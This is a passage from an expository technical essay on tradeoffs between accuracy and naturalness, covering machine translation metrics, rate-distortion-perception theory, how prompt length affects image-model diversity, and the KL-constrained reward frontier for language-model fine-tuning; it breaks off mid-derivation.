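*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the theory for translation. It treats a translation system as a conditional distribution $Q_{y|x}$ over target texts $y$, given a source text $x$. The system's accuracy is the negative of its average error, which compares each translation with the source, a human reference translation, or both. This definition covers nearly all the automatic scores in use. For example, chrF measures character overlap with the reference, while Comet, a neural network that predicts human ratings, uses both the source and the reference.

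They define naturalness over the system's translations of all source texts, pooled together. $Q_y$ is the distribution of these translations, $R_y$ is a monolingual reference distribution in the target language, and naturalness is $-D(Q_y, R_y)$ for some divergence $D$. A system is perfectly natural if no observer can tell its translations from text drawn from $R_y$.

The frontier is the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least $N$:

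$$A(N) = \max_{Q_{y|x}} \{\text{accuracy of } Q_{y|x}\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad -D(Q_y,R_y) \ge N.$$

By their Theorem 3.1, $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ grows, and it is concave if $D$ is convex in its first argument. As in restoration, proving a conflict also requires showing that the most accurate system is not perfectly natural.

Flamich and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" shows that the teacher is a woman. The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", loses this information, and restoring it with "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd. Japanese honorifics raise a similar problem, because a complete English translation would have to spell out the social relation between the speakers.

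The teacher example has the same structure as the summaries. English speakers usually don't mention a teacher's sex, so a translator who always mentions it does so more often than is natural. The conflict may be smaller in a longer text, where a "she" in the next sentence would naturally supply the missing information. Flamich and colleagues say they know of no current metric that checks this kind of detail, so the example illustrates a possible conflict but doesn't explain their measurements.

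### May natural English depend on the source?

Their argument that the conflict is nearly universal depends on the choice of $R_y$. Let $Q^*$ be the most accurate system and $Q^*_y$ its pooled output. This system is perfectly natural only if $R_y = Q^*_y$. A developer could choose $Q^*_y$ as the reference, which would make the most accurate system perfectly natural by definition.

Flamich and colleagues reject this choice because the definition of natural English would then differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese. They hold that $R_y$ must not depend on the source language, either directly or through the paired texts used to measure accuracy. Under that rule, $Q^*_y$ could equal $R_y$ only by coincidence, which they call "exceedingly unlikely in practice", so they conclude that there is almost always a tradeoff.

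This is a sensible rule about style. Translated text, even by human translators, often has recognisable quirks, known as translationese. A reference made of translations would count those quirks as natural.

However, a distribution of text also includes how often each topic appears. If a system translates a year of Japanese newspapers into English, the translations will mention Japanese elections far more often than English newspapers do. An ideal judge could use this to identify the translations even if an excellent bilingual writer had produced every sentence, and the system could remove the difference only by changing what the articles report. So part of the near-universal conflict may come from topics rather than awkward phrasing. Flamich and colleagues let developers choose a reference to suit the domain, which would shrink the gap. But the more closely the reference matches the subject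 matter of the source texts, the more it depends on them, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

The argument also doesn't show how large the conflict is, as Flamich and colleagues acknowledge. They expect a mild tradeoff when translating between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and a worse one between German and Japanese. A real conflict can be too small for any reader to notice.

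In an appendix, they drop the rule and use human translations as the reference. They prove that if a source text can have more than one translation, no accuracy measure can guarantee that the system scoring highest on it matches the human distribution and still matches it after small changes in the data. This extends Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 1 and has the same exception for ties. Suppose every acceptable translation gets the top score, and human translators always produce acceptable ones. Then a system that samples from human translations ties for the highest accuracy and is perfectly natural by this reference.

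For instructions in general, the rule is much harder to defend. A limerick is very unusual as a sample of English but natural as a reply to someone who asked for one. Flamich and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the rule and that other applications might reasonably drop it. Even some developers of translation systems relax it. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training with several rewards, one of which comes from a language model that penalises phrases a native speaker would not produce. The developers instructed this model not to penalise unnatural phrases that come from an unnatural source text, so their standard of naturalness depends on the source.

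The theorems therefore support a weaker claim about instructions than "almost always a tradeoff". If the reference is natural answers to the same instruction, the conflict starts only when the output has to comply more often than those answers do. Conflict is nearly guaranteed if the reference is chosen without regard to the instruction, but much of it then comes from that choice.

### What the translation experiments measured

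To estimate the frontier, Flamich and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the test set of WMT24, the 2024 round of a yearly translation competition. They measured accuracy with chrF and, separately, with Comet. They measured naturalness with log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), under a second language model, Gemma 2. Predictable text has a low log-perplexity. Their reference text, 20,000 entries from a collection of German news, had a lower log-perplexity than the output of any system they examined, so a lower value brought a system closer to the reference.

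For each sentence, Flamich and colleagues picked the candidate that maximized accuracy plus $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. They repeated this for values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 10,000 and plotted the averages. Accuracy fell as naturalness rose, and the curve was concave, which they take as confirmation of the theory.

The shape is weak evidence, though, because this procedure always gives a concave curve that never rises. Choosing candidates by a weighted sum of the two scores and then varying the weight traces the outer edge of the set of achievable averages, whatever the scores are, even random numbers. The experiment can show how much accuracy one must give up for a given gain in log-perplexity among these candidates.

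Even that estimate is optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues explain in another appendix. For each sentence, they chose the candidate that scored best against the human reference translation, which a real system never sees. They therefore computed $\mathbb{E}[\max \mathcal{L}]$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted sum, but the true frontier uses $\max \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]$, which can't be larger. Similarly, someone who sees each coin before calling heads or tails is right every time instead of half the time. Limiting the candidates to 1,024 outputs from one model can make the estimate too low, since they may not include the best translation. The systems that entered the competition all fell below the curve, and the ones that people rated highest were closest to it.

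Flamich and colleagues then looked at human judgments, using individual translation errors that the competition's annotators had marked and classified. They counted errors such as mistranslations and omissions against adequacy (accuracy of meaning), and those such as bad grammar and awkward style against fluency. Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, the more adequate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. The entry from the company Unbabel, which Flamich and colleagues say was clearly optimised for Comet, came first on automatic metrics. It had strong adequacy but weaker fluency, and human raters preferred other systems.

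Systems that don't dominate one another always form a downward curve, whether or not there is a hard limit. So although this pattern looks much like the one in super-resolution, the resemblance doesn't show that a hard limit exists here.

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson’s Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, had already described how selection produces this effect. They define the accuracy of a translation $y$ as $p(x|y)$, the probability of the source given the translation, and its fluency as $p(y)$. By Bayes' rule,

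$$p(y|x) \propto p(x|y)\,p(y).$$

A translator chooses among a few good candidates for which $p(y|x)$ is close to its maximum. The product of accuracy and fluency is then nearly constant, so when one is higher the other has to be lower. Lim and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that used numbers from a joint normal distribution in place of sources and translations. Among the best tenth of the candidates, accuracy and fluency traded off for most sources.

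They found the same thing in real translations. Human ratings of accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated more often than not among translations of one sentence, but positively correlated, at 0.39, across a collection of WMT translations. For "I issued you a refund of the book", one German version scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, out of 25 each, and a stiffer version scored 25 and 23. A third version compromised, scoring 24.3 and 24.7, less than one point below the maximum on each.

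The top systems in a competition are also a selected group with similar totals. Their anti-correlation shows that a single score leaves out a real difference between them, but it doesn't rule out a system that is better than all of them in both respects.

### Later work on translation

Researchers following up on Flamich and colleagues have mostly accepted the tradeoff and studied its effect on evaluation. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared pairs of translation systems on five WMT datasets. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, including 38 of 136 for English to German in 2024, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency. In the remaining pairs, one system was better on both, so at least the worse system fell short of any frontier.

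Shayegh and colleagues also made artificial systems by regrouping the existing translations. The first system got the most adequate translation of every sentence, the second got the next most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. Among these systems, the share of disagreements rose to between 49% and 71%, although the translations were the same. How severe the tradeoff looks therefore depends heavily on which systems one compares. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that the artificial systems are unrepresentative. They instead give different weights to real systems, so that an evaluator can choose how much adequacy should count relative to fluency. They cite the tradeoff as proved and don't reopen the question of the reference.

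The scores that developers optimise may explain part of the lost fluency. Shayegh and colleagues found that when adequacy and fluency disagreed, the total human error score agreed with adequacy 86% of the time, and most automatic metrics also agreed with adequacy more often than with fluency. A developer who maximises such a score may lose fluency that a better-balanced score would have kept.

Training for naturalness can have the opposite problem. In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues note that trying to vary the words in translations more can make the translations less accurate, and they propose training with several rewards to preserve both variety and accuracy.

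The most careful human ratings come from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen professional translators rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 for accuracy and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 100. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage per system, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation.

| Translator | Accuracy | Fluency |
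|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude-3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 |

Two machine systems beat the human translation on accuracy, but none did on fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. Among all eight translators they compared, accuracy and fluency gave different rankings for 8 of the 28 pairs (29%), in line with the earlier counts. But Dubformer beat Claude-3.5 on both scores and was about 16 points below the maximum on each, so these ratings leave ample room for a translator that is better on both.

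## Does more information ease the conflict?

A restoration algorithm has to trade accuracy against naturalness because the damaged copy leaves the original uncertain. A less damaged copy leaves less to guess, so the conflict should shrink. Compression theory lets us calculate by how much, because it studies a sender who sees the original and chooses how many bits to use to describe it. Extra bits ease the conflict, and enough of them eliminate it. A prompt is also a kind of description, but longer prompts help less reliably than extra bits do.

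### Adding naturalness to compression theory

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon began in the 1950s, describes how short a message can be if some error is acceptable. An encoder turns the original $X$ into a message, and a decoder turns the message into a reconstruction $\hat X$. The rate is the number of bits per symbol, such as a pixel. For an average error of at most $D$, the lowest possible rate is the smallest mutual information $I(X,\hat X)$, the number of bits the reconstruction provides about the original.

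Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added their measure of naturalness as a second constraint. The rate-distortion-perception function is

$$R(D,P) = \min\,\{\, I(X,\hat X) : \hat X \text{ has average error at most } D \text{ and perception index at most } P \,\}.$$

Setting $P=\infty$ gives back Shannon's function, and $P=0$ demands that the reconstructions have exactly the distribution of the originals.

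Matsumoto (2018), in *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources*, had already defined a similar function, with total variation as the divergence. Its decoder can't use randomness, so all the variety in the output must come from the message. In Matsumoto's worked example, an error of 25% takes about 0.19 bits per symbol if naturalness doesn't matter, but 1 bit, as much as a perfect copy, if the output must be perfectly natural. Blau and Michaeli let the decoder draw random numbers, so their version better fits image models, which start from random noise.

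Blau and Michaeli proved that no code can beat $R(D,P)$ but left open whether any code reaches it. Later work showed that some codes do, at least when the naturalness requirement applies to each symbol separately, according to Chen and Khisti's *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026).

Like the perception-distortion function, $R(D,P)$ never rises as $D or P$ increases, and it is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument. Requiring perfect naturalness raises the curve for at least some values of $D$ if some natural images are better blind guesses than others. Let $k(z)=\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,z)]$ be the average error of guessing $z$ without receiving any bits. A decoder that receives no bits minimizes its error by outputting only images where $k$ is lowest. A perfectly natural decoder must output every natural image as often as it occurs, so it is less accurate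 if $k$ is higher for some of them. For a fair coin, heads and tails are equally good guesses, so there is no conflict at any bit rate.

### A page of dots

Blau and Michaeli solve one case exactly, a source that produces 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p=0.1$, the source is like a page of dots, each black with probability 0.1 independently of the others. The error is the share of dots that come out wrong.

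If the encoder sends nothing, the decoder minimizes errors by leaving the page white, which gets 10% of the dots wrong. But no real page is blank, so to get the right share of black, the decoder has to blacken a tenth of the dots at random. It then misses nine tenths of the real black dots and blackens a tenth of the white ones, for an error of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. At the other extreme, 0.469 bits per dot are enough for a perfect copy, which is automatically natural. The paper's formula gives the values in between.

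| Bits per dot | Least error | Least error with perfect naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.469 | 0% | 0% |

The first tenth of a bit removes more than two thirds of the gap.

Blau and Michaeli saw the same pattern when they trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs on handwritten digits, varying the rate and the weight on naturalness. When they trained only for low squared error, the digits looked worse as the rate fell. The pairs trained for naturalness still drew convincing digits at 2 bits per image, where the encoder can send only four different messages, but most were the wrong digit. Replacing squared error with a measure that also compared neural-network features weakened the tradeoff somewhat but didn't remove it.

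### What perfect naturalness costs

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that

$$R(D,0) \le R(\tfrac12 D,\infty).$$

A perfectly natural reconstruction with squared error $D$ needs no more bits than an ordinary one with squared error $D/2$. Equivalently, at a fixed rate, perfect naturalness at most doubles the squared error, as in restoration. To achieve this, the encoder sends the same message as in the best ordinary code, and the decoder samples from the posterior.

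The actual cost is often much lower. Chen and Khisti give a formula for a Gaussian source, and with variance 1 and perfect naturalness it becomes

$$D = 2^{-2R} + \left(1-\sqrt{1-2^{-2R}}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the least error possible without a naturalness requirement, and the second is the error that this requirement adds. The added error is 100% of the first term at zero bits, 17% at half a bit, 7% at one bit and under 2% at two bits. The paper also reports that no source with the same variance has a higher error than the Gaussian at the same rate and level of naturalness.

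If whole sequences must look natural, not just each symbol, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the smallest achievable squared error is exactly double what it would be without the naturalness requirement, at every bit rate. More bits still help because they shrink the error, and doubling a very small error adds little.

### A prompt as a short description

When a user has one particular picture in mind, the prompt is a message that the image model decodes. Fifty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 780 bits, whereas a 500-kilobyte photograph takes four million, so an ordinary prompt is a very low-rate description of the picture.

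Others have drawn the same comparison. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write prompts for image models, includes tasks where the prompter must reproduce a target image. It defines the best prompt as the one that minimises the distortion between the target and the result, and likens this to encoding in rate-distortion theory. For language models, *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) defines the rate as the length of a shortened prompt relative to the original, and the distortion as the error in the model's answer.

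If the comparison holds, a one-line prompt is roughly like the 2-bit code for the digits. An image model can draw something natural from it, but probably not the picture the user had in mind. A more detailed prompt or a reference image should bring the output closer to that picture without making it look less natural. In the extreme case, the user uploads the target image and the model returns it.

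This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover prompts. $R(D,P)$ describes the best possible code, and a user's ordinary English is surely far from that. A longer prompt is also not always more informative. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) found that asking a vision-language model for concise image descriptions made them shorter and more specific.

The inference doesn't apply when the user has no specific target in mind. If the user would accept any dog, adding "asleep on a red sofa" just changes the request.

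It can also go wrong when the user wants a rare combination of things. The theorem assumes that the originals come from the same distribution that defines naturalness, and a violet giraffe in a cathedral doesn't come from the distribution of photographs. Suppose the user makes several independent demands, each met by one photograph in ten. Photographs that meet one demand are ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of KL divergence away from photographs in general, and those that meet five are 11.5 nats away. So each added demand makes the output less natural when it is compared with all photographs. Comparing it only with photographs that fit the prompt avoids this, but for the giraffe there may not be any, and the model has had little to learn from.

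Finally, unlike the theorem's decoder, real models don't use every bit they receive. *DetailMaster* (2025) tested ten image models on prompts ranging from under 250 to over 400 tokens. As the prompts grew longer, the models became less accurate about characters' attributes and positions and the relationships between things. Accuracy on attributes fell even for characters that appeared in the picture, so the decline wasn't only due to missing characters.

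### What longer prompts do to real models

Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements, in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*. They had a language model caption a million web images at four levels of detail, with median lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 8 words, and found real images to match each caption. They then generated 20 images from each of 5,000 captions per level, using the captions as prompts.

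They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images in a set. For consistency, a language model broke each prompt into simple yes-or-no questions, and a vision model answered them by looking at the picture. A third network, trained to predict how attractive people find an image, scored quality. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

| Median words in prompt | Diversity | Consistency | Aesthetic score |
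|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 0.92 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 0.84 | 5.16 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.80 | 5.02 |
| 8 | 3.97 | 0.76 | 4.98 |

People also noticed the loss of diversity. Nine annotators compared sets of images and judged the set from a one-word prompt more diverse than the set from an eight-word prompt 79% of the time.

With more detailed captions, the model's images varied less and followed the captions less closely. The drop in variety may not count against the inference, because real images that fit a detailed caption also vary less. For "Building", the real images had a diversity of 15.9 and the model's had 8.7. For "Golden domes and buildings against a clear sky", the figures were 8.5 and 4.4. Both fell by about half, so the model's shortfall shrank in absolute terms but not in proportion.

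The consistency score needs similar care because it is the share of a prompt's demands that the picture meets, and longer prompts contain more demands. In a separate test with longer prompts, Zhang and colleagues had people answer the questions for 500 images. The score fell from 0.92 for prompts of about 10 words to 0.81 for prompts of about 50. If the number of demands is proportional to prompt length, the pictures from the 50-word prompts still met more than four times as many demands as those from the 10-word prompts.

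One result favours the inference. As the web-image prompts became more detailed, the generated images as a whole tended to come closer to the real ones, both by a Fréchet distance like FID and by measures of how much the two sets overlap. But training could explain part of this, because many recent models learn from long, machine-written captions, which one-word prompts don't resemble.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model trained on four clusters of points labeled "white cat", "black cat", "white dog" and "black dog". They prompted it with "cat", using classifier-free guidance, which steers a diffusion model by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. The samples landed between the two cat clusters, where there was hardly any data. The KL divergence was 23.8, compared with 1.2 without the exaggeration. A model trained only on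 the general labels did much better when prompted with "black dog", with a divergence of 0.9 under the same guidance.

None of these scores measures how close a picture is to the photograph its caption was written for. They therefore don't test the central prediction, that a more detailed prompt brings the output closer to a target with less loss of naturalness.

### How much of the lost variety is avoidable?

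A perfectly natural decoder randomly fills in whatever the message leaves out, with the right frequencies. Current image models do this poorly, but a language model can fill in some of the details for them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to expand each prompt into 20 versions of around 30 words, each with different invented details. For one-word prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, this raised diversity from 5.6 to 14.7, slightly above that of the real images. Consistency fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and fewer of the generated images were within the range of the real ones, presumably because the details the language model tends to add differ from those in photographs.

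Very long prompts reduce variety even in details that they don't mention. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) tested four recent image models on 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words, written with the help of a language model. It compared each full prompt with its first sentence and its first three sentences. Diversity fell with length in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. Some loss is unavoidable, because learning more about a picture can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about the rest. But backgrounds and hairstyles also became more alike when the prompt didn't specify them, which the added text doesn't require.

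Ruan and colleagues recovered a little of this variety by randomly shifting the numerical representation of the prompt before generating each image. For Qwen-Image, the Vendi score rose from 1.32 to 1.49, while the average score for following the prompt fell from 86.6 to 84.8 out of 100. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) changed the starting noise instead. Diversity rose for prompts of every length, from about 20 characters to more than 500, and the score for matching the prompt stayed the same. These models therefore lose at least some variety that they could keep while following the prompt just as well.

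## What is the least that a gain in adherence must cost?

To find out how much of a loss of naturalness was avoidable, we need to know the smallest loss any method could have achieved for the same gain in adherence. We can calculate this minimum exactly if the base model and the reward are fixed and we measure the loss as KL divergence from the base model. For a given average reward, the system with the smallest loss is the base model with each output reweighted by an exponential function of its reward. If each output either follows the instruction or doesn't, we can do the calculation by hand.

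### The exponential tilt

As before, the frontier is the highest average reward $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ that any distribution $q$ can reach with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le B$. For a single prompt, with $r(y)$ as the reward of output $y$, the solution is the exponential tilt of the base distribution $p$,

$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right].$$

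The tilt multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\lambda$ is very large, the factors are all close to 1 and the tilt is nearly the base model. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had under the base model.

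Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilt is optimal by comparing every other distribution with it. For any $q$, the definition of $q_\lambda$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{\lambda} + \log Z_\lambda,$$

which we can rearrange as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda).$$

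Because KL divergence is never negative, the last term can only lower the average reward. If $\lambda$ is chosen so that the tilt uses the whole budget, $\mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda\|p)=B$, then any $q$ within the budget has an average reward of at most $\lambda B + \lambda\log Z_\lambda$, and only the tilt reaches this bound. The same equation shows that the tilt maximises the penalised objective $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ that developers commonly use in training.

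It also limits how much a nearly optimal system can differ from the tilt. If a method stays within the budget and its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most $\varepsilon/\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is tiny, this bound is loose, so a nearly optimal method might still be quite unlike the tilt.

The problem also comes up in operations research, with a cost in place of the reward. A planner who doesn't fully trust a model of future demand may want to know how high the expected cost could be if the true distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the model. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats this as a standard problem. Some of the most useful results about the frontier come from that field.

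### The exchange rate

The slope of the frontier tells us how much reward an additional bit of divergence buys. Write $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and $\psi(\beta)=\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\beta r}]$. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, gives both coordinates of a point on the frontier in terms of $\psi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r] = \psi'(\beta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda\,\|\,p) = \beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta).$$

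If we increase $\beta$ slightly, the average reward rises at the rate $\psi''(\beta)$, which is the variance of the reward under the tilt, as *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) also derives. The divergence rises at the rate $\beta\psi''(\beta)$. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\beta} = \lambda.$$

So at that point on the frontier, a small increase in divergence raises the reward by $\lambda$ times that increase. Moving further out requires a smaller $\lambda$, so each equal gain in reward takes more divergence than the last.

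At the base model itself, $\lambda$ is infinite and the frontier rises vertically. Lam's expansion for small budgets is

$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(r)\,\mathrm{KL}} \;+\; \frac{\kappa_3}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_p(r)}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\kappa_3 = \mathbb{E}_p[(r-\mathbb{E}_p[r])^3]$. It is positive when the base model occasionally does much better than usual, and this makes gains cheaper. If we keep only the first term and solve for the cost, it is the square of the gain divided by twice the variance. Improving the average reward by one tenth of a standard deviation therefore costs only about 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so an ideal judge who sees one output could tell such a system from the base model at most 52.5% of the time. The first gains are almost free.

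### A yes-or-no instruction

Suppose the reward is 1 for an output that complies with the instruction and 0 for one that doesn't, and that the base model complies 25% of the time, as the bakery model did. The tilt multiplies the odds of compliance, which start at one to three, by $e^{1/\lambda}$. The least cost of complying with probability $a$ is

$$a\ln\frac{a}{0.25} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{0.75}.$$

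| Compliance | Least KL from base (nats) | Exchange rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (base model) | 0 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0 |

Going from 25% to 26% costs 0.00026 nats. Going from 94% to 95% costs 0.039, about 150 times as much.

Full compliance requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is the base model's compliance rate. That is log 4 = 1.39 nats here, but it would be 4.6 nats if the base model complied 1% of the time and 13.8 if it complied once in a million outputs. With a graded reward, maximizing the average may mean always producing a single output, and the divergence is then the logarithm of one over that output's base probability. For a 300-token text in which each token had a base probability of one half, this would be 208 nats.

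Training runs usually apply one $\lambda$ to all prompts. This raises average compliance with the least departure from the original model, but it helps little with hard prompts. A $\lambda$ of 0.91, for example, raises compliance from 25% to 50% on one prompt but only from 1% to 2.9% on another.

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With $n=4$, it fails only if all four outputs fail, which happens with probability 0.75⁴, or 31.6%, so it complies 68.4% of the time. Its divergence from the base model is 0.41 nats, which is also the minimum the formula gives for 68.4% compliance.

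The match is exact because all compliant outputs get the same reward. If best-of-4 breaks ties at random, it returns a random draw from the base model's compliant outputs, or from its failures if all four fail. The procedure therefore changes only how often the model complies, as the tilt does. But a tie-breaking rule that favored shorter answers, for example, would take best-of-4 off the frontier, because it would add divergence without raising the reward.

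### Computing the frontier without training

In 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found two ways of writing the gain that turn the theory into a test for real language models. To get their Theorem 1, solve the definition of the tilt for the reward:

$$r = \lambda\log\frac{q_\lambda}{p} + \lambda\log Z_\lambda.$$

Averaging this over the tilt's outputs gives $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda\|p)+\lambda\log Z_\lambda$, and averaging it over the base model's gives $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_\lambda)+\lambda\log Z_\lambda$. The difference is the gain:

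$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\lambda)\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. At 50% compliance, its two parts are 0.144 and 0.131 nats, and 0.91 times their total is 0.25, the rise from 25% to 50%. The first part times 0.91 is what the gain would have been if reward had risen at its final rate per nat of divergence throughout. The second part times 0.91 is the extra gain that came from reward rising faster per nat earlier on.

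This formula requires the optimal model, which a developer doesn't have. Theorem 2 replaces it with a covariance under the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_p[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_p\!\left(r',\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that training optimises and $r'$ is the one we measure afterwards. They may be the same, but using two lets us predict side effects. In the bakery case, let $r$ be 1 for a correct sign and $r'$ be 1 for a picture with a street. At 95% correct signs, the covariance is −0.14, so the share of pictures with a street falls from 95% to 81% even with the best possible method. This happens because the base model paints one in five of its correct signs on a plain wall and none of its garbled ones, so making correct signs more common also makes plain walls more common.

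To estimate the frontier, one draws outputs from the base model, scores them, and gives each a weight of $e^{r/\lambda}$. Suppose 250 of 1,000 outputs comply. With $\lambda = 0.91$, each of these has a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1. Compliant outputs then have 750 of the total weight of 1,500, which means that the best model at this $\lambda$ complies half the time. The estimated divergence is the weighted average reward divided by $\lambda$, minus the logarithm of the average weight, or 0.549 − 0.405 = 0.144 nats. The same 1,000 outputs can be reweighted for every other value of $\lambda$ to trace the rest of the curve. (The printed definition of the estimator exchanges $r$ and $r'$ in one term. The roles here follow Theorem 2.)

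The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws. In tests on summarisation and safety, the estimated gain typically settled within 1,000 draws per query, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 for the final curves. They then found that common fine-tuning algorithms fell well short of the limit.

Estimates converge slowly when $\lambda$ is small because a few top-scoring draws then have nearly all the weight. The estimated divergence also can't exceed $\log n$, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 draws, because it compares $n$ weighted draws with $n$ equally weighted ones. If the base model writes a superb answer once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts will miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated frontier will be too low. A method could therefore beat the estimate slightly where $\lambda$ is small without contradicting the theorem.

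### The older square-root bound

Experimenters had noticed for some years that reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explained this with an upper bound. A reward is sub-Gaussian if its tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. In that case, every $q$ satisfies

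$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

This looks like the first term of Lam's expansion, but it holds at any distance from the base model, and $\sigma^2$ may have to be larger than the actual variance.

For normally distributed rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the bound coincides with the frontier. The tilt shifts the reward distribution up by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ without changing its width, and the resulting KL divergence from the original distribution is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of three requires 4.5 nats.

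For other rewards, the bound can be too loose. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma^2=1/4$. For the instruction with 25% compliance, the bound then allows 52% compliance at 0.14 nats, which is close to the true maximum of 50%, but at 1.39 nats it allows 108%. A developer who used the bound to judge a method would sometimes think the method could be improved when it couldn't.

Heavier tails allow larger gains, and very heavy tails leave no frontier. Suppose the chance that a base output scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for large $t$, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A system that produces such outputs once in a thousand attempts gains about 1,000 points on average and is only 0.02 nats from the base model. Going further into the tail allows an arbitrarily large gain with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. The tilt doesn't exist here because $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\lambda}]$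 is infinite. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their theorem places no restrictions on the distribution of rewards, but it does require this expectation to be finite, a condition that Lam states explicitly. Scores with a fixed maximum always meet it. The danger is greatest if the heavy tail comes from errors in a learned reward, although Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors.

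### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-$n$ was exactly optimal for a yes-or-no reward. To see what happens with graded rewards, let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. If the reward is continuous, so that ties never occur, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

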